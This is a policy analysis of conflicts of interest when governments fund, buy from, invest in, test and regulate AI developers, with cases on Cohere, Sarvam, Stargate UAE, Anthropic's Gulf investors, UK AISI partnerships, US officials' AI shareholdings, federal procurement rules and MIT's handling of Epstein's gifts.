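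The known conditions mostly concern location and timing. A senior official told Look, a reporter for the Canadian news site The Logic, that the government had received assurances the site would open in 2025. Other companies can also buy processing power there. The official added that Cohere was "very vocal about their Canadianness, and we want that to stay that way". Neither ISED's statement nor the final announcement mentions a term that would stop a foreign buyer from acquiring Cohere, though Canada can review foreign takeovers under a separate law.

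The money came from the AI Compute Challenge, a C$700 million programme with an application process. Government of Canada (2025) said it would prioritise projects that had a high return on public investment and scored well on sustainability. But Freeland announced Cohere's award one day after she launched the strategy, so officials must have been negotiating with the company before its competitors could apply under the published terms.

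ISED assessed the project's effects on the climate, nature and the economy. It found that Cohere's demand for computing might indirectly raise emissions, depending on where the data centre gets its power. ISED published no comparable assessment of what people might do with the models. The final announcement mentions Canada's AI safety institute and voluntary code for developers as separate policies, not as conditions of the funding.

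Canada also soon became a possible customer. In August 2025, two ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to look for uses of its AI in the public service. The memorandum let Cohere discuss departments' needs before they wrote tenders.

### India's processors for Sarvam

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.2 billion, over five years. (A crore is ten million.) One of the mission's aims was to build a large language model in India from scratch. In April 2025 the electronics ministry chose Sarvam to build one, and it later chose three other start-ups as well.

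Accounts differ on how many applications the competition drew. Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* reported that the ministry chose Sarvam from 67 applicants. Abhishek Singh, who runs the mission, later said it had received more than 500 submissions and put Sarvam in a group of 43 proposals for language models, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. The figure of 67 may include only the applications that arrived before the ministry made its first choice.

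Sarvam received use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. If all of them ran continuously, that would be about 18 million GPU-hours, twice the allocation for Apertus 1.5. Outlook Business puts the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, or roughly $11.5 million, while Angel One's *Sarvam to Launch India’s First LLM with Support from 40,000 GPUs* (2025) gives ₹111 crore.

It is also unclear how much of the bill the subsidy covers. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reports that sources told the news site Moneycontrol that foundation models would get free computing, while other AI work would get a 40% subsidy. The published sum fits the lower rate better, since ₹98.68 crore for 18 million hours is about ₹55 an hour. The ministry had said that users would pay less than ₹100 an hour after a 40% subsidy, which implies a full price of up to ₹167 and a subsidy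 of up to ₹67. Either the government got the chips very cheaply or somebody else paid a large part of the cost.

Shares may account for some of the difference. The government planned to take 1% to 2% of Sarvam through convertible instruments linked to the subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. A convertible instrument is much like a loan that later turns into shares, often when the company next raises money. Sarvam was raising $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, which would make the government's stake worth $15 million to $30 million. That is more than the published subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, so the instruments may cover computing that the subsidy does not.

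The public also gets the models. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan promised to open-source them, and TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* reported that the licences would let researchers and companies build on them. According to the website NeuronFeed, Sarvam trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters and released the weights of both in early 2026. India can therefore keep using the models even if Sarvam fails or a foreign company buys it, which is better protection than Canada's hope that Cohere will stay Canadian.

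Sarvam's models depend on foreign suppliers more than Indian officials' talk of sovereignty suggests. According to NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, Sarvam used NVIDIA's datasets and software libraries as well as its chips. NeuronFeed also lists NVIDIA among the investors in Sarvam's latest funding round.

### Stargate UAE and its safeguards

Stargate UAE is the one-gigawatt first phase of a planned campus near Abu Dhabi that could hold up to five gigawatts of data centres. At full load, this first phase would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do today, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official account on mohamedbinzayed.ae, lists OpenAI and Oracle as operators. Sheikh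 Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*.

By mid-November 2026 the site was still under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimates that it will reach its full gigawatt early in 2028 at a cost of $37.9 billion, and that G42 will probably own the chips OpenAI uses. That is far more than Canada's or India's sum. The UAE also gets much more than a national model, because it will host one of the world's largest AI data centres and an American developer will depend on it.

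OpenAI needed consent from the US government, which controls exports of advanced chips. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as the company's first partnership to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", and says such partnerships are "rooted in democratic values", though the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that American critics were more worried about the country's ties to China, because Chinese companies might get American chips and know-how there.

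The two governments answered with a framework that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". They would restrict the computing power to large American cloud companies and approved providers, and check customers' identities. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting US technology. It also agreed to match its spending on the campus with investment in the United States.

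The US government has since relaxed its strongest control, the export licence. In July 2026 it let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, and let OpenAI and seven other US companies do the same for their projects in the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). A licence lets officials examine a shipment and attach conditions before it leaves. Without one, they depend more on the buyer's promises and on later inspection. G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval if they have not become US companies by the deadline, but the rule does not define what that involves.

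Diplomacy had a good deal to do with the timing. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the United States allowed the UAE to buy advanced AI chips in bulk after the UAE had actively helped the American military campaign in the Middle East. Such help is a reason to reward an ally, but it doesn't show that the chips are secure.

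The governments and companies announced fewer measures to protect model weights. Cisco is supplying "zero-trust" security, in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. This should help against hackers and stolen passwords, but less against a government with legal power over the building, the electricity and some of the staff. OpenAI could keep its training runs in the United States, but answering customers' requests on servers in Abu Dhabi would still require a working copy of the model there. Inspectors can find missing chips by counting them, but they couldn't detect stolen weights that way because copying leaves the original in place.

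The site has also become a military target since the announcement. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video in April named Stargate. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was splitting the larger campus plan into smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities. With more sites, OpenAI would have to protect copies of its weights in more places.

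### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 Dario Amodei sent Anthropic's staff a Slack message explaining why the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED made it public in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei wrote that the investment would probably enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside", adding "I'm not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

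Amodei's main argument was that Anthropic needed the money. He estimated that Middle Eastern investors had $100 billion or more to offer, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the leading developers without some of it.

Amodei then addressed the charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic had opposed building huge AI data centres in the Gulf, but its competitors were going ahead. He saw no contradiction in wanting a rule that stops everyone from doing something and, once that effort fails, reluctantly doing a version of it. In his view, a company that abstained on principle would be the only one to lose out, and the data centres would still be built.

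He also distinguished investment from hardware. He objected to data centres in the Gulf because authoritarian governments could use control of the hardware for military power or as leverage over democracies, whereas a shareholder with no other rights gets only a financial return.

On that basis, Amodei proposed that Anthropic look for narrow, purely financial investment and refuse if investors asked for more, such as data centres in their countries. He admitted that even this carried a risk. Investors who might put money into the next round have some influence without any contractual right, because the company wants to keep them happy. He suspected that the largest sums would be hard to get without concessions, and proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making any.

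The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The memo is compatible with that view if Gulf investors really are passive. The argument about competitors is weaker, because on its own it could be used to justify almost anything that competitors do. Google could have used it to defend its classified agreement, since OpenAI and xAI had signed first. Amodei limits his argument by distinguishing between profit and control, so it matters a great deal whether Anthropic keeps to that distinction.

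MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, the same month Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. EnterpriseAM also names Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as an investor, along with vehicles linked to Mubadala and IHC, two large Abu Dhabi investment groups. A company can consistently accept these investors and refuse the Pentagon's contract if it decides based on who controls the use of its models, though the Pentagon had a stronger claim to that control than any foreign shareholder.

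Outsiders cannot check whether the investors got anything more than shares. Anthropic's 26 October filing for its stock market listing does not show how much the Gulf funds own, because none holds the 5% that would require disclosure. At the valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion that investors expected, a fund could own more than $70 billion of shares and still be below that threshold. The listing should weaken the informal influence that worried Amodei, because Anthropic will be able to raise money from the public. Anthropic will also have less say over who buys its shares.

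### Has the US government taken a stake?

As of December 2026, the US government had discussed owning part of a frontier developer but had not announced a deal. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had been pressing the idea on the Trump administration for about a year when Trump said in June that sharing AI companies' wealth with Americans would be "a beautiful thing". People in the industry envisioned stakes of 1% to 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50%, paid in stock, that would give the public direct ownership.

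On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. One version of OpenAI's idea was for several AI companies to donate shares to a public fund, according to the Miami Herald. Also on 2 July, a source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in an interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalising the laboratories. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

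The Trump administration has taken stakes in other companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its total from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours small government. Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* lists 22 of the 41 deals as only announced. The best-known holding is about 10% of the chip maker Intel, and Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia too.

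How much a small stake matters depends on the rights attached to it. The U.S. government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in OpenAI could let officials block a release they thought dangerous or press for one they wanted, whereas shares donated to a public fund might carry no votes.

### Funder, customer and regulator

A government that funds a company wants it to succeed. As a customer, the government wants a good product at a low price, and as a regulator, it should be willing to delay or forbid that product. When one government funds, buys from and regulates the same company, strict regulation by some officials reduces the value of what their colleagues have paid for. The company can also guess that its failure would embarrass the government.

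| State and developer | Money | Custom | Shares | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Cohere | Up to C$240 million | Memorandum on public-service uses | None announced | Canada, with a voluntary code for AI developers |
| India and Sarvam | Subsidised processors | The national identity agency uses Sarvam's voice tools | 1–2% planned | India |
| UAE and OpenAI | G42 builds the data centre | Agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies | MGX has invested | UAE for the site, US for the chips |
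| US and OpenAI | Pentagon prototype award | Pentagon and civilian agencies | 5% reportedly discussed | US |

Canada avoids part of the problem by taking no shares in Cohere, so its treasury does not gain when the company's value rises. But ISED, which funds Cohere, is also home to the AI safety institute and the voluntary code, and its ministers have publicly treated the company as a national champion.

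India insists that the models be open, so outsiders can test them without asking Sarvam or the ministry. The planned shareholding, however, would give the government a financial reason to favor Sarvam, though 1% or 2% of a company of Sarvam's size is a small sum for a national government. Officials are more likely to be swayed because they chose Sarvam to show that India can build its own model.

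OpenAI's arrangement in the UAE has the clearest separation, since the host supplies the site and much of the money while another country controls the chips. The April 2027 deadline adds to this separation because G42 and Core42 will have to satisfy American officials again. But the separation is incomplete. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the rule would stay vague "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". OpenAI has also been drawing closer to its host. It signed another series of agreements in Abu Dhabi while regional funds were discussing a place in its next financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Officials negotiating over the data centre know that OpenAI may also want that investment.

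An American stake in OpenAI would create the sharpest conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that a referee with "a personal stake in the teams" creates many problems. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who gets the contract if the Pentagon owns shares in one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI in February 2026, its order to stop using Anthropic's Claude would probably have helped a company it partly owned, and Anthropic could have added that to its case.

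Supporters of public ownership reasonably reply that the public will bear many of AI's costs and should share in the profits. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and noted that the stake would also give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. An independent fund with non-voting shares would keep most of the benefit and partly separate the money from the officials who regulate or buy AI.

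Publishing the terms would help too. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to send congressional committees the unredacted terms of its past loans and share purchases within 30 days. The rule would not cover shares held by other departments, or shares that a developer gave to a public fund.

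## Conflicts of interest: governments that fund and test, and people on both sides

A government that has funded a developer or bought from it may be reluctant to regulate it strictly, and testing the developer's models raises the same problem. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests those companies' models for dangerous capabilities. American critics have focused more on individuals, including technology executives who serve as part-time Army officers and officials who owned shares in a developer while their department did business with it.

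### The British memoranda

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. Each covers both the use of the company's products in public services and the company's work with AISI.

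| Company | Published | Public services | Work with AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 February 2025 | Tools to help people find government information and services online | Continued research on capabilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Possible uses across government, including justice, defence and education | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information |
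| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer, and a Gemini based on England's national curriculum | Priority technical access to frontier models, and joint research |

All three are voluntary and create no legal duties. Google DeepMind's runs for 36 months and, according to DSIT's press release (2025), involves no financial commitments.

Google DeepMind could therefore withdraw AISI's priority access without breaching a contract. AISI is not a regulator and cannot delay a release, so it needs the companies' goodwill to test models early. If it published a harsh report, it might lose some of that goodwill and embarrass the ministers who announced the partnership. These incentives are not evidence that AISI has softened a finding. The companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with AISI, since they hope to sell to the government that employs its testers.

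The published rules on separating these roles concern purchasing. All three memoranda leave future procurement decisions open. Google DeepMind's also states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition, and that the two sides have "no intent" to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in a later purchase. Those clauses protect other bidders. None of the memoranda has a rule separating AISI's testers from the officials who promote or buy the same companies' products, though DSIT may have one internally.

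The first memorandum did lead to further work. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for people looking for jobs. Anthropic wrote that the project "builds on" the memorandum. DSIT may have chosen Anthropic fairly, but a company that has spent months discussing a ministry's needs knows more about them than a competitor that first reads about them in a tender. Cohere's memorandum with Canada is another example.

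Critics have said more about dependence on American suppliers than about testing. Tech Policy Press described the OpenAI agreement, along with a deal for Google Cloud to train civil servants for free, as part of a continuing effort to embed dominant US companies in British public institutions. The government replies that the agreements aren't binding and that later purchases will follow the usual law. That addresses favouritism in a particular tender, but it does little about dependence that builds up through free training and trial projects.

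The timing of the Anthropic memorandum also drew attention because the government changed the Institute's focus from safety to security at the same time. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) put both decisions in one headline but described them as separate. Google DeepMind presents its commercial and research work with Britain as connected. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) calls the company's research with AISI an important part of its broader collaboration with the government.

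### Developers' money in the Alignment Project

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that developers help pay for. It supports outside researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK government announced it in *The Alignment Project* as a £15 million fund and named Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, a cloud company, among the backers. According to DIGIT, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing, including up to £5 million in cloud credits, and private investors could offer venture capital.

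OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute put the fund's new total at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or about a fifth. The UK government also lists charities, a Canadian research institute and an Australian ministry as backers. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the fund by then supported 60 projects in eight countries.

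OpenAI says its money will affect how many projects AISI can support but not which ones win, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* from the news aggregator Particle News. AISI oversees the selection, which is better than OpenAI choosing its own grantees. Because the fund pools money from several companies and governments, no single donor can easily claim a project as its own. The grants also go to outside researchers, not to the AISI staff who test OpenAI's models.

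A donor can still influence the grants without voting on them. AISI plans more rounds and presumably wants its backers to pay again, so it might hesitate to fund a project likely to show that a donor's main safety technique fails. Applicants might also expect AISI to hesitate and not propose such a project. AISI could reduce these risks by publishing the reviewers' names and their ties to donors, and by having companies commit money for several rounds in advance.

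### Energy and Commerce in the United States

The US Energy Department is similarly both a scientific partner of Anthropic's and a tester of its model, Claude. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to collaborate on the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science with the help of the national laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the department, has also tested Claude for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

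On paper, the Commerce Department keeps testing more separate from sales to government than Britain does. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements cover testing and research, while the British memoranda also include plans to sell the companies' products to public services. But the department also promotes exports of American AI and decides on licences for advanced chips, so the companies have more at stake in their relations with it than test results.

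### Technology executives as Army officers

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. According to Euronews (2025), two of them were chief technology officers, Andrew Bosworth at Meta and Shyam Sankar at Palantir. The other two were Kevin Weil, chief product officer at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, an adviser at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. McGrew had been OpenAI's chief research officer until late 2024. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense that there was "an urgency to change and transform the Army" (*Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’*, 2025).

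The officers serve part-time and advise senior leaders. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that they serve at least 112 hours a year and have discussed subjects including munitions supply chains, industrial investment, autonomous systems and defence against drones. Three more executives joined in June 2026.

The Army described the safeguards in firmer terms over that year. At first a spokesman stressed that the officers would not make purchasing decisions, and Military.com reported that they would not have to recuse themselves from all business dealings with the Pentagon. In 2026 another spokesman told Business Insider that recusal was "mandatory" for any matter affecting the officers' financial interests. He also listed financial disclosures, annual ethics training and a legal review of each assignment. Both accounts can be true, because an officer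 can stay out of matters that affect his own finances while his company keeps selling to the Pentagon.

Recusal works best for specific decisions, such as whether to award a particular contract. An officer who tells generals that the Army should buy more commercial software may benefit his company without discussing any contract. Sankar's position is the most delicate because Palantir has won an $823 million Army contract for intelligence analysis, and he reportedly holds more than $200 million in its shares and options.

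The officers may also learn what the Army plans to buy. They are not allowed to share information with their civilian employers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Blaze. But an executive who has heard what the generals worry about could obey that rule and still use the knowledge when his company decides which products to build. The same report said the unit would help the Army acquire more commercial technology, which is in tension with the assurance that its members stay out of purchasing.

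OpenAI's Pentagon award, worth up to $200 million, was announced within days of Weil's commission. The timing looked bad but is weak evidence of favouritism, because a month later the Pentagon gave awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, none of which had an executive in the unit. On 1 July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. In a letter reported by MeriTalk, it pointed out that the men had kept their industry jobs.

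Little is public about how the companies approved these roles. Bosworth said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, supported his decision to join. A company that lets an executive advise a large customer has its own conflict of interest to manage, and it could decide in advance which sales that executive must leave to colleagues.

### Officials with shares in AI companies

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or certain business partners. An official can sell the asset that creates the conflict, stay out of the matter or obtain a written waiver, and some small holdings are exempt.

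Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, promised in an ethics agreement of 20 March 2025 to sell his shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies within 90 days of his confirmation (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). He could keep his shares in Perplexity, an AI search company, and Cerebras, a chip maker, as long as he recused himself from matters that affected them. For Cerebras, ethics officials reasoned that this would not substantially limit his ability to do his job.

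Michael also had a stake in xAI, which he valued at $500,000 to $1 million in March 2025. Roston (2026), in *US Defense Official Overseeing AI Reaped Millions Selling xAI Stock*, traced what happened to it through his disclosures for the Guardian:

- Michael took office in May 2025, and in July the Pentagon chose xAI for one of its four AI awards.
- On 18 December he received a certificate of divestiture for the shares. Such a certificate normally lets an official postpone capital gains tax on a sale that ethics rules require.
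- On 22 December the Pentagon announced a second agreement with xAI, to put its models on the GenAI.mil platform.
- On 9 January 2026 he sold the stake for between $5 million and $25 million, or five to fifty times its declared value. (The forms ask only for ranges.)

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told the Guardian that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI shares "while he's involved in AI matters". The Pentagon replied that Michael was fully complying with the law.

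The dates do not prove a violation. Michael oversees the Pentagon's talks with AI companies, but the disclosures do not show what part he played in the two xAI agreements, and he would have stayed within the law if he had carefully recused himself. The Pentagon could help clarify his role by publishing any recusal he signed.

Michael also negotiated with Anthropic while he owned part of xAI, a competitor. He and Amodei were negotiating by 4 December, according to Judge Lin's order, so the overlap lasted about five weeks. He had sold the shares by the time the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It is debatable whether a dispute with Anthropic would "directly and predictably" raise the value of xAI. Removing one of four suppliers probably helps the other three, but nobody could have known in December which of them would gain. When the talks with Anthropic broke down, Michael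 contacted OpenAI himself, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the Pentagon brought in xAI too.

Michael declared a stake in Perplexity worth $2 million to $10 million, according to Gizmodo, which followed up a report by The Lever. Perplexity competes with Anthropic and has an agreement to supply federal agencies, but no direct Pentagon contract. Perplexity has also offered Claude to its own customers and could lose from Anthropic's troubles, which weakens the suspicion that the stake explains Michael's hostility to Anthropic.

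Recusal also gets harder as an official's responsibilities grow. By October 2026 Michael belonged to President Trump's task force on "super intelligence". The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. An official with those responsibilities would often have to recuse himself if he kept large holdings in the industry.

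David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, relied on ethics waivers. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). A waiver is supposed to explain why the government should have the person's services despite the investments. Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked rigorous and objective analysis.

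Sacks was a special government employee, a category for people who work no more than 130 days a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) explained in a letter that such employees have more flexible ethics rules because their service is meant to be short. They may, for example, take private pay for time they spend working for the government. Because Sacks shaped policy and did not award contracts, his work is harder to connect to one company's profits, but a single decision could affect hundreds of his investments at once. He has since said he is no longer in the post, according to the website AI Directory.

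Recusal can leave some conflicts of interest in place. Michael Obadal, now under secretary of the Army, planned to keep his equity in Anduril, a defence technology company, when he took office. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged him to sell, arguing that recusal would not be enough because some Army work helps Anduril without meeting the narrow legal definition of a "particular matter". A contract meets that definition, and a rule aimed at a few identifiable companies usually does too, but a broad strategy for modernising the Army may not, even if it leads to large orders for one supplier.

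Obadal's later purchase of SpaceX stock is a smaller matter. He bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of it on the day the company went public in June 2026 (Levinthal, 2026, *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*). SpaceX has combined with xAI, so its shareholders now own a stake in an AI developer. Tesla had already received clearance to exchange its xAI investment for SpaceX shares (Bloomberg, 2026, *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO*). The Army replied that Obadal had used an ordinary brokerage account, as any member of the public could. SpaceX has no Army contracts, and a federal exemption generally covers holdings of up to $15,000 in a publicly traded company, whereas Michael's stake in xAI was far larger and xAI was private.

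### The federal rule on organisational conflicts

An official can sell shares, but a company cannot sell off its interest in its own products. The Federal Acquisition Regulation deals with this problem in subpart 9.5. The Government Accountability Office sorted such conflicts into three types in a 1995 decision, and procurement lawyers still use its categories:

- *Biased ground rules*: a company helps set the terms of a competition that it may enter.
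- *Impaired objectivity*: a company's work for the government includes judging its own products or a competitor's.
- *Unequal access to information*: a company learns something through government work that other bidders don't know and that would help it win.

The official in charge of a purchase must look for these conflicts early and deal with the significant ones before awarding the contract. The surest remedy is to keep the company out of the later competition. For unequal access, the agency can give every bidder the same information, or the company can set up a firewall between the staff who have the information and the staff who write the bid. For impaired objectivity, someone else can do the judging. A firewall does little about biased ground rules, because a slanted specification benefits the company even if the staff who wrote it never speak to the staff who write the bid.

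The head of the agency, or a senior delegate, can waive the rule in writing if applying it would not serve the government's interest. Before refusing a contract because of a conflict, an official must give the company the reasons and a reasonable chance to respond.

Congress ordered an update to the wording in December 2022, and regulators proposed one in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire Regulation, and agencies began to apply the new text through temporary deviations. A company therefore has to check both the long-standing text and the version that applies to the particular purchase.

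The Regulation also does not govern other transaction agreements, so the standard rule does not automatically cover the advice and risk forecasts that developers must give the Pentagon under their July 2025 awards. The Pentagon can write its own conflict-of-interest terms into such an agreement.

### A developer that writes the test and then takes it

Suppose the Department of Labor wants a model to summarise benefit claims. It pays a developer $300,000 to help write the standards for judging bids. The developer proposes a test on handling long documents, worth 60% of the marks, and a test on factual accuracy, worth the rest. The developer then bids for the $40 million contract to supply the model.

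The developer's model scores 95 on long documents and 70 on accuracy, while a competitor's scores 75 and 90. The developer counts long documents for 60% of the total and accuracy for 40%, so its own model wins by 85 points to 81. If those percentages were reversed, the competitor's model would win by 84 to 80. These ground rules are biased, though the developer's staff may sincerely believe that long documents matter most, perhaps because they have spent years building a model that handles them well.

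If the department also pays the developer to run the tests, the developer's objectivity is impaired because it is testing its own model. If the developer saw real claim files or the test questions while drafting the standards, it has unequal access to information. It could even train its model on the questions, which would make the scores meaningless.

Under the long-standing text, a company that helps prepare the work statement for a competition generally may not supply the system. The same applies to a company whose material leads directly and predictably to that statement, so calling the document "evaluation standards" would not necessarily avoid the rule. The rule does not apply if the company is the only possible source, if it helped develop and design the system, or if more than one contractor helped write the statement.

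The department could write the draft itself, ask several developers for comments and keep control of the final text. That would usually leave all of them free to bid, and the department would get the expertise it lacks. The test might still suit large developers, who could all favour a requirement that a smaller company left out of the discussion would struggle to meet. An independent laboratory with nothing to sell would be a safer author, if the department can find one that understands the latest models.

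The developer needs to think about all this before it accepts the $300,000. The team that advises agencies may not know that colleagues in sales are preparing for the $40 million contract. A central reviewer who sees both can decline the smaller job, or accept it only if the department brings in other companies and supervises the drafting.

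## MIT: central approval of outside money at a university

Universities have managed conflicts of interest like these for much longer than AI developers, because professors look for their own funding and may own shares in the companies that offer it. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), researchers find the money and central offices decide whether to accept it. Those offices did not stop MIT from taking $750,000 from Jeffrey Epstein after his conviction for sex offences. MIT has since rewritten its rules on gifts. It also separately reviews projects connected with China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

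### Research contracts and grants

A researcher who wants outside funding must send the proposal to Research Administration Services (RAS) five business days before the sponsor's deadline, so that MIT can review it before endorsing it. RAS then submits the proposal. It also negotiates and accepts federal awards and some others on the university's behalf, according to MIT's *About Research Administration Services*. A second office handles some research agreements, so a small group of central staff shares the authority to sign.

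These staff are not fully independent of the deals they approve, because they can also negotiate them. MIT's *By sponsor* describes senior employees who specialise in one sponsor's rules and can lead a negotiation, approve the award and sign it up to a dollar limit. Under central review, someone else would approve what they had negotiated. However, they don't depend on the money for their own research, which removes the strongest motive for accepting bad terms.

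Federal funders also require the university to ask whether a researcher stands to gain from a deal. Under the US Public Health Service's rule, which covers grants from the National Institutes of Health, researchers must disclose financial interests related to their university work, generally those above $5,000. If the university decides that an interest could directly and significantly affect the research, it must manage the conflict and report it to the funder before spending any of the grant.

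Under MIT's *Application of Guiding Principles*, researchers may not take sponsorship or gifts for their MIT work from a privately held company in which they have an interest. They also may not represent such a company in talks with MIT, or MIT in talks with the company. They report outside work every May (Zuber and Lester, *Mitigating risk in international and outside professional activities*), and MIT can make them give it up (MIT, 2025). No MIT office may review or negotiate their private consulting contracts, so the university can know about a job without knowing its terms.

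### The separate route for gifts

MIT's *General Gift Acceptance Principles* define a gift as cash or property for which the donor receives nothing of material value in return. Whether money counts as a gift or a sponsored award affects who checks it, which is why Harvard's *Gift vs. Sponsored Award Policy* tells staff to classify it with "utmost care". If the checks on gifts are weaker, a questionable funder has a reason to prefer that its money be classed as a gift. *Gifts vs. Grants*, a 2017 briefing for MIT staff by Canizares, Spitzer and colleagues, noted that private money was a growing share of the university's revenue while federal research funding was flat or falling.

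Epstein's money came as gifts. He was a financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to two felonies, including procuring a person under 18 for prostitution. After he was arrested on new charges in 2019, MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate. Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, found ten donations totaling $850,000. Nine came after his conviction, including $525,000 for the Media Lab, a research laboratory that Joi Ito directed, and $225,000 for the work of Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering.

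Lloyd told MIT staff in June 2012 to expect a donation, but named Epstein's assistant instead of Epstein. A week later, the assistant identified Epstein as the donor. The employee handling the gift knew nothing of Epstein's history, and MIT's president, Rafael Reif, signed a routine thank-you letter, one of about 500 a year. By November the fundraising office had found Epstein's criminal record and entered it in the donor database. Nobody told a senior official, and MIT took another $50,000 about two weeks later.

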